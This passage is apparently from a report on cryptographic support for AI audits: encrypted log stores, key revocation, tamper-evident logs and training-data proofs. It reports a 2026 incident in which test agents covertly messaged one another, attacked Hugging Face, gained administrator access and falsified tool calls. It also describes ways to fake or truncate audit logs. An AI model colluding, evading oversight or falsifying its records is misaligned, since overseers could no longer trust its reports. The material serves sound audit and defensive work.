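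These updates protect new records, but auditor 3 can still open old ones. Sahai and colleagues give the example of a dismissed employee who keeps his key, breaks into the server and decrypts every file he was once allowed to see. The owner could decrypt and re-encrypt everything, but that would expose secret keys to a server constantly connected to the outside world.

Their solution, ciphertext delegation, lets the host further restrict access to stored records without reading them. In the 2006 scheme, the host removes a label by deleting that label's part of the ciphertext, Tᵢ^s. It then draws a new random number *s′* and uses the public values Tᵢ and Y to multiply each remaining part by Tᵢ^s′ and the masked message by Y^s′. The result is M·Y^(s+s′) with parts Tᵢ^(s+s′), which looks exactly like a new encryption with fewer labels.

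To use this for revocation, every record gets labels that track its time period. With four periods, written in binary as 00, 01, 10 and 11, the labels are 0x and 1x for the first digit and x0 and x1 for the second. A key update for period 10 requires a record to have both 1x and x0. Each night, or at the end of whatever period the developer chooses, the host deletes labels to move the records to the next period.

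| Current period | Clock labels on the stored record | Key updates that open it |
|---|---|---|
| 00 | 0x, 1x, x0, x1 | 00, 01, 10, 11 |
| 01 | One copy with 0x, x1; another with 1x, x0, x1 | 01, 10, 11 |
| 10 | 1x, x0, x1 | 10, 11 |
| 11 | 1x, x1 | 11 |

An auditor removed after period 01 never receives a usable update for period 10, so they can no longer open any of the old records once the host advances to period 10. The host doesn't need to know who was removed. With daily periods over ten years, it would store at most 12 copies of each record's encrypted symmetric key.

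The method doesn't work if keys can contain NOT, because deleting a label could then let a key open a record it couldn't open before. It also relies on the host to delete the earlier versions. A host that can remove clock labels can also remove other labels. If it removed "incident" from a record, an investigator's key for incidents would no longer open that record, and nothing in the ciphertext would show that it had changed.

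In another approach, the authority splits each auditor's key into two shares and gives one to the auditor and the other to a server. To open a record, the auditor sends part of the ciphertext to the server, which applies its share only if the auditor is not on a list of removed users. The auditor then finishes the decryption. Removing an auditor takes effect at once and requires no changes to the records or to anyone else's key.

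The server also sees which records an auditor opens. Unlike ordinary ABE, this design needs a live service that stays honest for as long as the records matter. Garrison and colleagues note that a design of this kind in Ibraimi's 2011 thesis doesn't deal with removed users who kept key shares from earlier requests.

### What revocation costs

Garrison and colleagues studied whether it is practical for organisations to change access rights under encryption. They took the starting permissions from six real datasets, including one from a university and a list of US Veterans Administration healthcare permissions. A random model generated the changes, up to 30% of which were removals. They ran 100 one-month simulations for each dataset. Instead of ABE, they used identity-based and ordinary public-key encryption, which need less computation, so their figures are a lower limit for ABE.

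Removing one user from a role required hundreds or thousands of encryptions on average. It also required new symmetric keys for about ten files in the university dataset and tens or hundreds in most others. The computation usually took more than two seconds on a workstation and often more than 20. Garrison and colleagues conclude that the overhead is "likely prohibitive", partly because these figures leave out storage, communication and the difficulty of coordinating simultaneous changes.

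This conclusion is too pessimistic about computing time for audits. A developer with a few dozen outside investigators could spare 20 seconds, or even several hours, each time one of them left. With key-policy ABE, the developer would have to re-encrypt every record that the investigator's key could open, give the labels on those records new versions and issue new keys to everyone whose policy used the old versions. If the investigator's key covered 100,000 log entries, updating the symmetric keys at Chiu's speed would take about 1.6 hours.

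Delayed re-encryption is a more serious problem for logs. To save work after someone loses access, Garrison and colleagues wait to re-encrypt a file until another user next edits it. Nobody edits an archived log, so its contents would never be re-encrypted. The alternative is to download, re-encrypt and upload every affected file immediately. In the simulation of one dataset, with 35 users and over 3,000 permissions, this increased the total number of file encryptions by 63%.

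Updating only the ABE part takes the host much less work, but Garrison and colleagues argue that it isn't enough, because a reader can save the symmetric key of every record they are allowed to open. At 32 bytes each, the keys to a million records fill 32 megabytes. Someone with that file can still decrypt the records after the host has tightened every policy, because the records are still encrypted under the same keys. The same objection applies to the ciphertext delegation described above when ABE protects only the symmetric keys. Sahai and colleagues expect employees to show some discretion while employed, and suggest enforcing it with access logs.

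Later work has tried to reduce the cost or deal with saved keys:

- Contiu, Pires and colleagues (2018), in *IBBE-SGX*, manage groups inside a trusted execution environment. Membership changes are about 16 times faster than with ordinary hybrid encryption, and the data needed to distribute the group's key is about a million times smaller. But the system works with lists of named users, so it can't admit an auditor whom nobody has yet appointed.
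- Qi and Zheng (2021), in *Crypt-DAC*, have the host wrap a file in another layer of encryption at each removal. A saved file key no longer opens the new version. In the simplest version of this idea, the layers and the list of keys would grow with every removal, so Crypt-DAC adds techniques to limit their size. But because the host receives each new layer's key, it could help a removed user read the file.
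- Berlato, Carbone and Ranise (2021), in *Cryptographic Enforcement of Access Control Policies in the Cloud*, turned the scheme by Garrison and colleagues into a working tool that can run with any cloud provider.
- Ditu, Berlato and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Performance of User Revocation in Cryptographic Access Control*, are exploring the use of trusted execution environments to hide symmetric keys from the users themselves, who would then have nothing to save. The work is at an early stage.

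The problem remains unsolved in general. *Multiparty Authorization for Secure Data Storage in Cloud Environments* (2025) still describes re-encryption after each removal as a substantial burden on the data owner.

No scheme can take back what someone has already read or copied. Hiding the symmetric keys in hardware doesn't help if the investigator has saved the decrypted text or taken notes. Revocation therefore protects only unread records, and an investigator who downloads and decrypts everything on the first day loses nothing when access ends. The host could limit how many records each person downloads per day so that more remain protected by revocation, but this would also slow down honest investigators.

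### Urgent access

If an AI agent is still inside a bank's network, investigators may need its logs within the hour. Computing a key takes very little time, so most of the delay comes from waiting for approval. A regulator could avoid the delay by holding an emergency key to every record, but one theft or abuse of that key would expose everything that keys limited to specific records were meant to protect.

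A better arrangement might be to prepare keys for limited emergencies, such as one for each day's agent logs. Several escrow agents could hold the keys jointly, with staff on call, and release only those for the days investigators need. The released keys would still open many unrelated records, but not the whole archive.

Governments and cryptographers have argued over a similar choice since 1993, when the US government proposed the Clipper chip for encrypting telephone calls. Two federal agencies would each hold half of every chip's key, so that police with legal authority could listen in. In 1994 Matt Blaze showed that users could get around this. The caller's chip sent a data field that police needed to recover the key, but the receiving chip checked it with only a 16-bit checksum. A caller could try about 65,000 values to find a fake field that passed.

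Supporters of such "exceptional access" argue that courts can authorise searches of homes and phone lines, and that encryption should not keep evidence from investigators who have a valid warrant. In 2016 the FBI tried to make Apple help unlock a San Bernardino attacker's phone, and dropped the case after finding another way in. Ian Levy and Crispin Robinson of the British intelligence agency GCHQ argued in 2018 that access could be targeted, without giving governments unlimited power.

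Opponents reply that criminals and foreign governments can exploit the same access. *Keys Under Doormats* (2015), by 15 security specialists, warns that stores of keys attract attackers, that the extra complexity creates new flaws, and that every government will want the same powers. The concern about attackers gained support in 2024, when US agencies reported that hackers linked to China had broken into American telecommunications companies and copied information that law enforcement had requested under court orders.

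Only some of these objections apply to AI audits. People on an encrypted call may want nobody else to have a key, but a developer can normally read its own logs already, so an emergency key wouldn't reduce users' privacy from the developer. It would still let another organisation read their conversations, and it would be worth stealing for as long as the records existed.

Some researchers have tried to reduce the danger by making every use of exceptional access leave a public trace. Jonathan Frankle and colleagues proposed in 2018 that judges, police and companies post sealed commitments to their orders and actions on a public ledger, with proofs that they followed the rules. The public could count the orders without learning whom they concerned. But officials who have the key can still skip the ledger and act in secret.

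In 2021, Matthew Green, Gabriel Kaptchuk and Gijs Van Laer designed systems in which decryption is impossible unless a public record exists. Their methods are practical when the warrant comes before the message. Opening messages sent before the warrant requires a much more powerful kind of encryption, which nobody can yet run efficiently. Most audits fall into the second case, because the logs exist before anyone knows there is something to investigate.

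A developer could still use a weaker safeguard, in which the escrow agents release a key only after a request appears on a public log. Using a key secretly would then require as many dishonest agents as it takes to issue one. To avoid warning the people under investigation, the log could at first show only a sealed commitment to the request, and the agents could publish the request itself after the investigation ends.

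## Can an auditor trust the encrypted records to be complete and true?

An investigator with the right key still sees only what the host returns from what the developer uploaded. If a search for Northfield Bank finds nothing, that doesn't prove the agent never contacted the bank. The host may have left out the matching entries, somebody may have deleted them, the developer may never have uploaded them, or the agent's software may have recorded something false.

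| Failure | Can cryptography detect it? | What detection requires |
|---|---|---|
| The host omits matching records | Yes | A signed summary of the store, made before upload |
| Someone alters or deletes stored records | Yes, up to the last published checkpoint | Linked entries and a checkpoint that another party holds |
| The developer withholds or mislabels records | Only in part | An early commitment, or a second record from someone else |
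| The records were false when written | No | Evidence from outside the log |

### Checking a search result with a hash tree

A cryptographic hash function turns data of any length into a short string, typically 256 bits, and nobody can feasibly find two inputs with the same hash. Before uploading its records, the developer hashes each encrypted record, then repeatedly hashes the results in pairs until one hash, the root, is left. The developer then signs the root. This structure is a Merkle hash tree, the best-known example of an authenticated data structure, which lets people check answers from a host they don't trust.

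Suppose four incident records, dated 2, 3, 5 and 9 July, have the hashes 5, 8, 4 and 6. A toy rule combines a left hash *a* and a right hash *b* into 3*a* + *b*, modulo 11. The left pair gives 3·5 + 8 = 23, which reduces to 1, and the right pair gives 3·4 + 6 = 18, which reduces to 7. Combining these results gives the root, 3·1 + 7 = 10.

If an auditor asks for the record of 3 July, the host returns it with the hashes 5 and 7. The auditor hashes the record, gets 8, and combines it with 5 and 7 to get 10, which matches the signed root. If the host had changed the record so that its hash was 3, the auditor would get 6 instead of 10. With a million records, the host has to send only 20 hashes, or 640 bytes, along with the record.

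This proves that the record is genuine, but the host must also prove that it left nothing out. Because the tree lists records by date, the host can answer a search for 3 and 4 July with the matching record and the dates of its neighbours, 2 and 5 July. If the host hid the match, it would have to present 2 and 5 July as neighbours, but the auditor would see that they are first and third in the tree. For keyword searches, the developer can put each list from the encrypted index in the tree, so that the host must return the whole list or fail the check.

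An auditor can check the hash of a ciphertext without being able to decrypt it. However, if the host deletes labels every night to shut out former auditors, the ABE part of each ciphertext keeps changing, and a hash of the whole ciphertext no longer matches. The developer could instead hash only the parts that stay the same, which are the symmetrically encrypted record and the original list of labels. If an auditor's current key matches those labels but doesn't open the record, the auditor knows that something is wrong.

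### Proving completeness without revealing hidden records

The neighbours in such a proof may be records that the auditor has no right to know about. *When Query Authentication Meets Fine-Grained Access Control* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a doctor who is allowed to see records of only one disease. If the proofs reveal that other records exist, the doctor can work out how common other diseases are in the database.

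Their solution uses a fictitious role that nobody holds. The data owner signs an entry for every possible value of the search field, such as every day of the year, whether or not a record exists for it. Each signature is tied to an access policy, and the policy for an empty day requires the fictitious role. For each day, the querier receives either a record or proof that they may not open the entry. They can't tell a hidden record from an empty day.

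The proof must also not reveal which missing role blocks the querier's access. Suppose the real roles are "safety", "privacy" and "security", and the record for 3 July requires "safety AND privacy". If the querier has only "security", the host converts the owner's signature into one for "fictitious OR safety OR privacy", which lists every role the querier lacks. The host can do this without the owner's signing key. A day with no records produces a proof with the same policy.

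The conversion is possible only if the querier's roles don't satisfy the original policy, so a dishonest host can't use it to withhold a record that the querier is allowed to read. For date ranges, one signature can cover a block of inaccessible days. The querier then checks that the blocks and the returned records together cover the range. *vABS*, by Ji, Xu and colleagues, demonstrates this search with health records.

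The scheme needs a signature for every possible value, so it suits only fields with a limited range. A grid of 365 days and 20 models has 7,300 cells, which is manageable, but there are about 141 trillion possible ten-letter words. Xu and colleagues also leave the search field unencrypted for simplicity and assume that the host and the queriers don't collude.

### Altered and deleted log entries

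Logs grow constantly, so a simpler structure often suits them. In the 2004 audit log, each entry contained the hash of the one before it, forming a hash chain. If someone changes entry 400, its hash no longer matches the one in entry 401. Serial numbers also reveal a missing entry, but Waters and colleagues prefer hash chains because serial numbers let an attacker target each entry on its own. *SELL v1.0* (Jalali and Davenport, 2019) added sequence numbers and digital signatures to searchable encryption. Its software took about 10 milliseconds per keyword search with 10,000 log lines loaded.

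Someone who controls the whole log can still change an entry and recompute every later hash, or cut off the end. *BioFirewall* (2026), which describes a screening system for AI agents that design genetic sequences, points out that a valid chain stays valid when its end is removed. A shortened log therefore looks like a complete log of fewer events.

The remedy is to store a checkpoint, made up of the latest hash and the number of entries, where the log's owner can't change it. Waters and colleagues suggest publishing the hash through a third party such as the New York Times. Once a developer has published a checkpoint for 1,000 entries, an auditor can detect any change to them. The developer can still rewrite newer entries without detection, so hourly checkpoints leave up to an hour of entries exposed. A checkpoint also can't restore a deleted entry, so recovery requires a copy stored elsewhere.

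An auditor can compare two checkpoints without rereading the whole log. *No Decision Without a Record* (2026) credits Crosby and Wallach with a tree of hashes, which gives a short proof that a longer log extends an earlier one. For a log of a million entries, the proof needs a few dozen hashes.

Bruce Schneier and John Kelsey devised a way to protect entries made since the last checkpoint from intruders:

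1. The logging machine and a trusted third party agree on a secret, A₀.
2. The machine uses A₀ to encrypt the first entry and to compute an authentication code for it.
3. It hashes A₀ to get A₁, erases A₀, and uses A₁ for the next entry. It repeats this after every entry.

Hashing can't be reversed, so an intruder who finds A₅₀₀ on the machine can't recover A₄₉₉ and forge an older entry. The third party can recompute every secret from A₀ and check the whole log.

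No such method controls what a machine writes after an intruder compromises it. The intruder can log false entries with A₅₀₀ and the secrets that follow from it, or delete old entries that nobody has copied. The third party can detect a gap in the middle of the log, but if the intruder deletes the last hundred entries and stops the logging, the third party will notice only if it has some other reason to expect a longer log.

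A bigger weakness for audits is that changing the keys over time protects a log from intruders but not from its owner. A developer that plans to rewrite its log can keep a copy of the initial key, A₀. Frequent checkpoints with an outside party are therefore more useful to an auditor.

### Records that never reach the store

A hash chain protects an event only after it is recorded. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), a tamper-evident recorder for AI agents, excludes completeness from its goals because it can't ensure that every event reaches the recorder.

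Zhao and colleagues (2026) prove in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* that this limit applies to every log that the audited party writes alone. Suppose an agent sends two emails that a person approved and a third that nobody approved, and its log omits the third. The signed log would be identical if the agent had sent only the first two, so no check based on this log alone can reliably confirm that a person approved every email.

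In a worked example by Zhao and colleagues, an agent's log passes every check and lists three emails with attachments. The company's mail gateway, which a different team runs, lists four. The log therefore doesn't cover everything sent from the account, but the agent shares that account, so someone else may have sent the fourth email. An auditor could refute the company's claim that approval was always obtained with one email that clearly lacked it, but confirming the claim requires an independent record that would have shown any violation.

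Software can also block an action until it has saved a record. *No Decision Without a Record* describes a system that gives an agent permission to act only after safely storing a record of that decision. This prevents accidental gaps, but a developer can still create one deliberately by letting the agent bypass the system.

Mislabelled records are easier to find than missing ones, because they are in the store. A signed hash tree prevents the developer from changing a label later, but it can't show that the label was right. An auditor could pick records at random after the developer has signed the root, get the symmetric keys for only those records, and compare their contents with their labels. If 1% of the labels are wrong, a sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one wrong label. Since the sample will contain records unrelated to the investigation, someone other than the investigator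 should read it.

### Tying a model to its training data

A developer can commit to a training corpus by publishing the root of its hash tree before training starts. An auditor can later check that the encrypted corpus at the host is the same one, but the developer might still have trained the model on something else.

Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, proposed linking the two with a "proof of training data". The developer hashes every document, then hashes all the results together with a random number. The final hash is the seed that determines the model's starting weights and the order of the data. Changing one bit of a document would produce an unrelated order, so the developer can't later find a cleaned-up dataset that fits the same training run.

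The developer saves copies of the model during training and gives them to a verifier, along with the data and code. A language model does unusually well on text it has just seen, so for each segment of the training run, the verifier measures how much the model improved on a few of the documents it supposedly saw, compared with documents held out of training.

This also gives an estimate of how much data the developer skipped. For example, an auditor could find the level of improvement that 10% of held-out documents fall below. Suppose only 1% of documents fall below that level when the developer trains on a whole segment. If the developer secretly skipped half of the segment, about 5.5% would fall below it, which is the average of 1% for the trained half and 10% for the skipped half. Dividing 5.5% by 10% gives an estimate that 55% of the segment was skipped, slightly more than the true 50%.

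These tests add about 1.3% to the computation used for training if the verifier samples 1% of the data. They can't find undeclared data, because the verifier doesn't know what to test for. Retraining a segment can expose undeclared data, because the result differs from the developer's saved copy. In experiments on a 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2, Choi and colleagues could detect a 5% addition of computer code to one segment this way.

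The researchers acknowledge that the method would miss modest additions to a few segments, so it can't yet detect copyright violations. It also doesn't cover reinforcement learning, where the data isn't known in advance, and it lets the verifier see the developer's data, code and weights.

Liu and Sharma take the idea furthest in *Training Witnesses* (2026). For every training step, their software adds a signed entry to a chain, with a hash of the data and compact fingerprints of the model before and after the step. It then replays a random 1% of steps to check that the declared data produces the recorded change. This catches added and removed data. In tests on models with up to 2 billion parameters, the software slowed training by at most 19% when two processors shared the work.

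Replaying 1% of steps works best against large-scale cheating. If undeclared data affects 500 steps, there is only a 0.7% chance that none of them is replayed, but a single bad step has a 99% chance of escaping replay. The system also relies on a sealed program on the developer's machine, which Liu and Sharma assume the developer can't alter or imitate.

Zero-knowledge proofs of training could avoid that assumption and keep the data secret, but they are still slow. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) reports that proving one fine-tuning step for a model with 3 to 13 billion parameters takes two to four minutes, about a thousand times as long as the step itself. At that rate, a run of 10,000 steps would need two to four weeks of proving. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) avoids this delay by proving only how a finished model scores on text that the auditor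 chooses, but such a proof doesn't tie the model to any training data.

If the audited party chooses the dataset, a proof about that dataset generally does not show that the party used it to train the model. *Certification of Machine Learning Models via Directional Sharpness* (2026) explicitly excludes forged datasets from its threat model.

Publishers can gather some evidence without the developer's help. *Data Provenance Auditing of Fine-Tuned Large Language Models with a Text-Preserving Technique* (2025) describes imperceptible marks that an owner adds to documents before releasing them. The owner can later test a model's outputs for signs that somebody fine-tuned it on those documents. The test assumes that the developer hasn't tried to defeat it.

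### False entries in an intact log

An AI agent's log usually comes from its harness, the program that passes messages between the model and its tools. Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hearsay*, added a hash chain to one harness and made the harness falsify its log. In 14 runs it left out the model's reply, and in another 14 it added a sentence that the model had not written. The chain passed verification in all 28 runs because nobody had changed the entries after the harness wrote them.

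A real case in July 2026 involved falsified transcripts. Logs can also be misleading by accident. SWE-agent, a widely used harness, rejects a reply if the model requests several tool calls at once, and records neither the reply nor the rejection. This or a similar fault affected 19 of SWE-agent's 28 runs with one model.

An auditor who reads logs carefully will still often miss alterations. When Dai and colleagues altered one item in each of 115 logs, the best AI reader flagged 49% of the altered copies and 5% of the originals. A panel of people flagged 37% of the altered copies and 10% of the originals. None of the 16 agent frameworks that Dai and colleagues examined keeps a record that an outsider can check without trusting the software that wrote it.

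Dai and colleagues got much better results by keeping a second log, outside the harness, of everything that passed between the harness and the model. Comparing it with the harness's own log exposed 64 of 66 alterations, with no false alarms on 84 clean logs. But an AI developer testing its own agents may run the harness, the model and the second log. For an audit, somebody else would have to keep the second log, or at least receive its hashes as the agent runs.

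### Evidence from outside the log

The host's bills are one independent source for checking the logs. Suppose the developer's logs list 40 runs of a cyberattack test, each using 10 processor-hours, but the bill for that project is for 600 hours. The developer would need to explain the other 200 hours. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes a more formal version, in which data centre operators keep a register of the workloads they run. Bills don't show what a run did, and a developer that owns its data centres has no outside host to bill it.

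Network records are more detailed. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) proposes devices that hash all data entering or leaving a data centre. An auditor who receives only the hashes can later pick some at random and require the developer to submit the matching data to a secure facility for checking. If the developer has misreported 0.1% of the records, 3,200 random checks have a 96% chance of exposing it. The checks could reveal that a developer had withheld user conversations, but not that it had withheld events that stayed inside the data centre. Nobody has yet built the device, but in the Northfield case an investigator could already compare the agent's log with the bank's own record of logins.

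Interviews can cover things that logs don't record. In the email example by Zhao and colleagues, a log shows that somebody clicked to confirm an email, but not what that person understood or intended. An engineer may also know that nobody uploaded a particular log, or that two teams used the same label differently. Staff can misremember or protect their employer, so an auditor should use interviews mainly to find out which other records to request.

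An auditor with access to the model can also check a logged answer by calculating how likely the model was to produce it from the logged prompt. An extremely unlikely answer is probably forged or from another model. Simply rerunning the prompt will rarely reproduce the answer word for word, because models generate text partly at random and hardware adds small differences. To check an agent's log, the auditor also needs the original tool results, because a web page the agent read may have changed since.

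A developer could cheat this test by rerunning the model until it gave a harmless answer, then logging that answer in place of the real one. The false entry would pass because the model could have written it. To detect the switch, the auditor would need a record from the time of the original run, such as a hash of the real answer that a network device recorded as the answer left the data centre.

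## How would such a system have served a real investigation?

In July 2026, about 1,200 AI agents that OpenAI was testing on a hacking benchmark exchanged messages they were not supposed to be able to send. About 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face. OpenAI then let three outside researchers examine its records: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities and behaviour, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), published on 26 August, describes in unusual detail what they could and couldn't see.

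Nobody used attribute-based or searchable encryption in this investigation, and the investigators don't discuss either, so this example is hypothetical. Suppose OpenAI had kept a copy of every agent transcript with an outside host, encrypted under key-policy ABE with labels for the model, test and date, and with a searchable index of the text.

### The terms of access

On 29 July, OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions. Six covered which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions and whether they worked together. The seventh, which OpenAI added, was whether the benchmark had contributed to the behaviour. The agreement left out how training had produced the behaviour, whether it was part of a broader pattern, and how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked.

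OpenAI set the period as 26 June to 13 July, but almost all the records came from 7 July or later. According to OpenAI, its agents had used unauthorised message boards since May and continued to compromise its infrastructure after 13 July.

The investigators originally had two days at OpenAI's offices, but OpenAI invited them back twice, for six days in total. They couldn't search its systems directly but could ask for datasets. They took no payment, though OpenAI gave them free use of its models, worth about $400,000. They could describe the general scope and terms of their work, but OpenAI could redact any other non-public information from their report.

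METR had asked for more in a proposal it published shortly before the investigation. The first column below is based on The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

| What METR wanted | What the investigators got | Could an encrypted store supply it? |
|---|---|---|
| To run every model involved | Only GPT-5.6 Sol, which made up about 5% of the agents | No |
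| Complete transcripts, or the means to reconstruct incidents | About 1,300 transcripts, close to complete for one week | Yes, if the software had saved them |
| Interviews with staff | Conversations with nine researchers | No |
| AI classifiers run over training data | Nothing, since training was out of scope | Only if someone decrypted the data first |

The other 95% of the agents ran on an unreleased model. OpenAI said it had "deactivated, encrypted, and restricted it from research access", even for its own researchers. A decryption key alone would not have helped the investigators much, because they would also have needed OpenAI's hardware and software to run the model.

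### Finding the right transcripts

The investigators received the transcripts in stages, and each time they returned, OpenAI raised the limit on how much text they could process with its models.

| Visit | Transcripts available | How OpenAI selected them | Limit per minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29–31 July | About 80, later about 285 | Signs of steps in the intrusion | 40 million tokens of text |
| 5–6 August | The same 285 | The same | 180 million |
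| 15–16 August | About 1,300, including 1,196 from a new search | Any mention of the message board, 7–13 July | 400 million |

For the first set, OpenAI's staff searched for terms such as Hugging Face's web domain and the vulnerabilities the agents had used. On the second visit, the investigators tested how complete this set was. They picked 100 messages at random from the board and tried to find the agent that wrote each one. Fifteen were about the attack, and the investigators could trace only three of those to a transcript they had. OpenAI later found six of the 15. It then repeated the test with about 300 messages about the attack, traced 25% of them, and estimated that the set contained roughly 30% of the activity.

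For the third visit, OpenAI used a much simpler rule and selected every benchmark transcript from 7 to 13 July that contained a short piece of text identifying the message board. This produced 1,074 transcripts from the unreleased model and 122 from GPT-5.6 Sol. When the investigators sampled another 100 messages, they found the exact step that wrote 93 of them and the probable author of six more.

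They conclude that the agents in this set wrote well over 95% of the messages, though the set captures only a little over 90% of the activity on the board because the transcripts have gaps. One failure in 100 doesn't quite rule out that agents outside the set wrote nearly 5% of the messages. Even so, this set was far more complete than the first.

Searchable encryption would have suited the third search well. The investigators would have needed a search token for one known string, and a host with an inverted index could have found 1,196 matches in about a millisecond. At the speed Bethencourt and colleagues measured, decrypting the matches under a policy with three labels would have taken about 20 seconds.

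The investigators already had about 150,000 messages from the board on their first visit, so they could probably have chosen the string themselves. They would then have had the nearly complete set about two weeks earlier. That would have mattered, because Greenblatt wrote that their understanding of the incident "shifted greatly" on the last visit (quoted in Jackson and Ford, 2026, *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem*).

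But the string would have had to be in the index. Nobody had a reason to choose it as a keyword before July, so OpenAI would have had to index the full text of every transcript. The string is also part of a longer file path, so an index of whole words could miss it.

If the host had seen a search return 1,196 matches soon after a widely reported attack, it could also have guessed roughly how many agents were involved almost four weeks before the investigators published the number.

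An ABE key would have been less precise than the search. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on the benchmark, and a key for "this benchmark AND 7 to 13 July" would have opened all their transcripts from that week. OpenAI couldn't have labelled transcripts "used the message board", because it didn't know about the board when the agents ran. A token that decrypts only the entries it matches, like the one in the 2004 audit log, would have limited access better.

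The first selection relied on a search for signs of known intrusion steps, which mainly finds agents that took those steps. It missed about 70% of the activity, and an investigator searching an encrypted store with the same terms would have missed the same activity.

### Dates, and wider requests

ABE can easily enforce a date limit. The key's policy could have covered exactly 26 June to 13 July. Some of the data OpenAI actually provided ran past 13 July, and the investigators cut the later data from their graphs.

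One label per transcript would still have been too coarse for an agent that started on 13 July and kept running the next day. The logging software would have had to encrypt each step separately and label it with the time. The investigators would then have known when each step happened. Their transcripts had only approximate start and end times, and OpenAI said it couldn't reconstruct the time of each step with the time and computing power available.

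The investigators estimated these times from moments when an agent happened to see a clock. In a test on about 139,000 known times, their median error was 12 seconds, but the largest was about nine hours. If the software had labelled each step before encrypting it, the investigators would not have needed these estimates.

Strict date limits would also have made it harder for the investigators to look beyond the period OpenAI chose. In the real investigation, they could at least discuss with OpenAI's staff what had happened before and after it. A key for 26 June to 13 July would not decrypt anything from May, even material that turned out to be relevant.

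The requests for wider datasets show that much of the delay came from decisions. On 3 August, the investigators proposed a broader set of records but offered to continue with what they had if OpenAI preferred speed. OpenAI chose to continue with the existing records, saying that compiling the complete set would take substantial extra time. On 12 August it offered a fuller set, and two days later it agreed to provide most of what the investigators requested in a revised proposal.

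A searchable archive would have removed much of the work of assembling the data. But each change of scope would have required a new key or token, and if OpenAI issued them, it could still have refused or delayed. An outside issuer could have acted faster if its agreement with OpenAI allowed it to widen the scope.

### Evidence outside the logs

The agents had created the message board outside OpenAI's logs, in a cache where OpenAI kept temporary copies of software packages. A developer that encrypts its agent logs for future auditors has little reason to include such a cache, so the encrypted store would probably not have contained the main record of how the agents cooperated.

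The agents started their messages with the same two letters, and filtering for those letters reduced the copy of the cache from about 20 million entries to 1.2 million. A simple prefix search would have done the same filtering if OpenAI had included one.

Searching for words inside the messages would have been much less useful. About 87% of the 1.2 million entries were fragments of some 6,000 files, most of which were compressed. Someone would have had to reassemble each file, and decompress it if necessary, before indexing its words.

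The investigators also worked with an OpenAI researcher to check whether the two-letter search had missed anything in the other 18.8 million entries, and they found no sign of deliberate messages there. With an encrypted store, they would have needed a key to a random sample of those entries.

Agents also communicated outside this part of the cache. OpenAI estimates that it held at least 95% of the unauthorised messages that agents sent through the package system. The investigators also found that some agents had shared files through outside services. A search of the store cannot find those files unless a transcript mentions them.

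OpenAI copied the board on 20 July. By its own account, agents had gained administrator access to the computers running the package system by 19 July, so they may have been able to change or delete messages. The investigators think this is unlikely but can't rule it out. Regular copies kept by an outside host would have let them check older messages against a version the agents couldn't reach. A developer might be more willing to make such copies if the host couldn't read them.

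At least 96 of the transcripts, or over 7%, contained falsified tool calls, where the command or result shown differed from what had really happened. All the cases the investigators found were small and obvious tests, although their AI classifier missed some known cases. Neither ABE nor a tamper-evident log would have exposed these entries, because they were false when written.

### Reading by AI

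Most transcripts were very long, often millions of tokens, so the investigators had AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading. The agents read all the transcripts 12 times, each time looking for a different kind of behaviour, such as deceiving humans or helping other agents. If the average transcript had five million tokens, one pass over 1,300 of them would take about 16 minutes at the final limit of 400 million tokens a minute, compared with 2.7 hours at the original limit.

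Decryption could easily keep up with 400 million tokens a minute. At four bytes per token, that is about 27 megabytes a second, which an ordinary laptop can decrypt with a symmetric cipher. But GPT-5.6 Sol could process only decrypted text, so encryption would not have protected the transcripts from whoever ran the model.

In this case, OpenAI ran the model that the investigators used. Blind key issue could have hidden their search terms from OpenAI, but they would then have typed their questions into its model, where OpenAI could have seen them. OpenAI also decided how fast the investigators could read, and its misuse filters interfered with their work until it gave them a version of the model without those filters.

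A list of search terms could not have replaced this reading. The investigators' first search for deception missed the falsified tool calls, which they found only when they followed up that search on their third visit. They found another way agents were communicating by chance, while searching for attempts to delete messages.

GPT-5.6 Sol was also a questionable choice for reading the transcripts, because agents running on it had taken part in the attack. The investigators found that it often adopted the viewpoint of the agents whose transcripts it was reading, and they can't rule out that it misled them.

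An investigator with an ABE key could in principle decrypt the transcripts elsewhere and analyze them with another company's model. OpenAI would then have to let a rival's computers process the reasoning of its unreleased model. An open-weight model on the investigator's own machines would avoid this, but the investigator would have to pay for the computing.

In experiments on three simulated auditing tasks, Goyal, Cen and Ho found that data, computing power and access to a model's internals can partly substitute for each other. Data and computing power mattered more for estimating whether a classifier treats two groups equally, while access to the model mattered more for detecting manipulated answers and lies. The experiments used small classifiers and existing language models, so they don't show how much the Hugging Face investigators lost by not having the main model. But they suggest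 that a key to the transcripts would have been a poor substitute for the model on questions about deception.

OpenAI's staff also helped in ways that a store of records could not have. They explained how they had assembled the datasets, looked up exact times for 20 steps so that the investigators could check their estimates, and repeated the completeness test on a larger sample.

### Keeping the records safe afterwards

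The investigators worked at OpenAI's offices, so they didn't have to store most of the evidence themselves. Remote access through an encrypted store would make METR's own security more important. METR (2026) describes a problem in May 2026 with a public tool for viewing transcripts. A bug could have let outsiders query unpublished data, and the tool's database accidentally included some outputs from sensitive models. METR believes nobody accessed those outputs. An independent researcher found and reported the bug.

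ABE could have limited this kind of mistake. If the transcripts had stayed encrypted and the viewing tool had a key only for public models' transcripts, a sensitive transcript in the wrong database would have remained unreadable, provided it was labelled correctly.

### Bargaining over the report

The investigators submitted at least six versions of their report between 1 and 21 August, and OpenAI sent its last redactions on 24 August. A private version contained more than 100 verbatim excerpts from the agents' reasoning. OpenAI limited the public version to 30 to protect its intellectual property, so the investigators paraphrased some of the others. They state that OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions, except where they note otherwise in the report.

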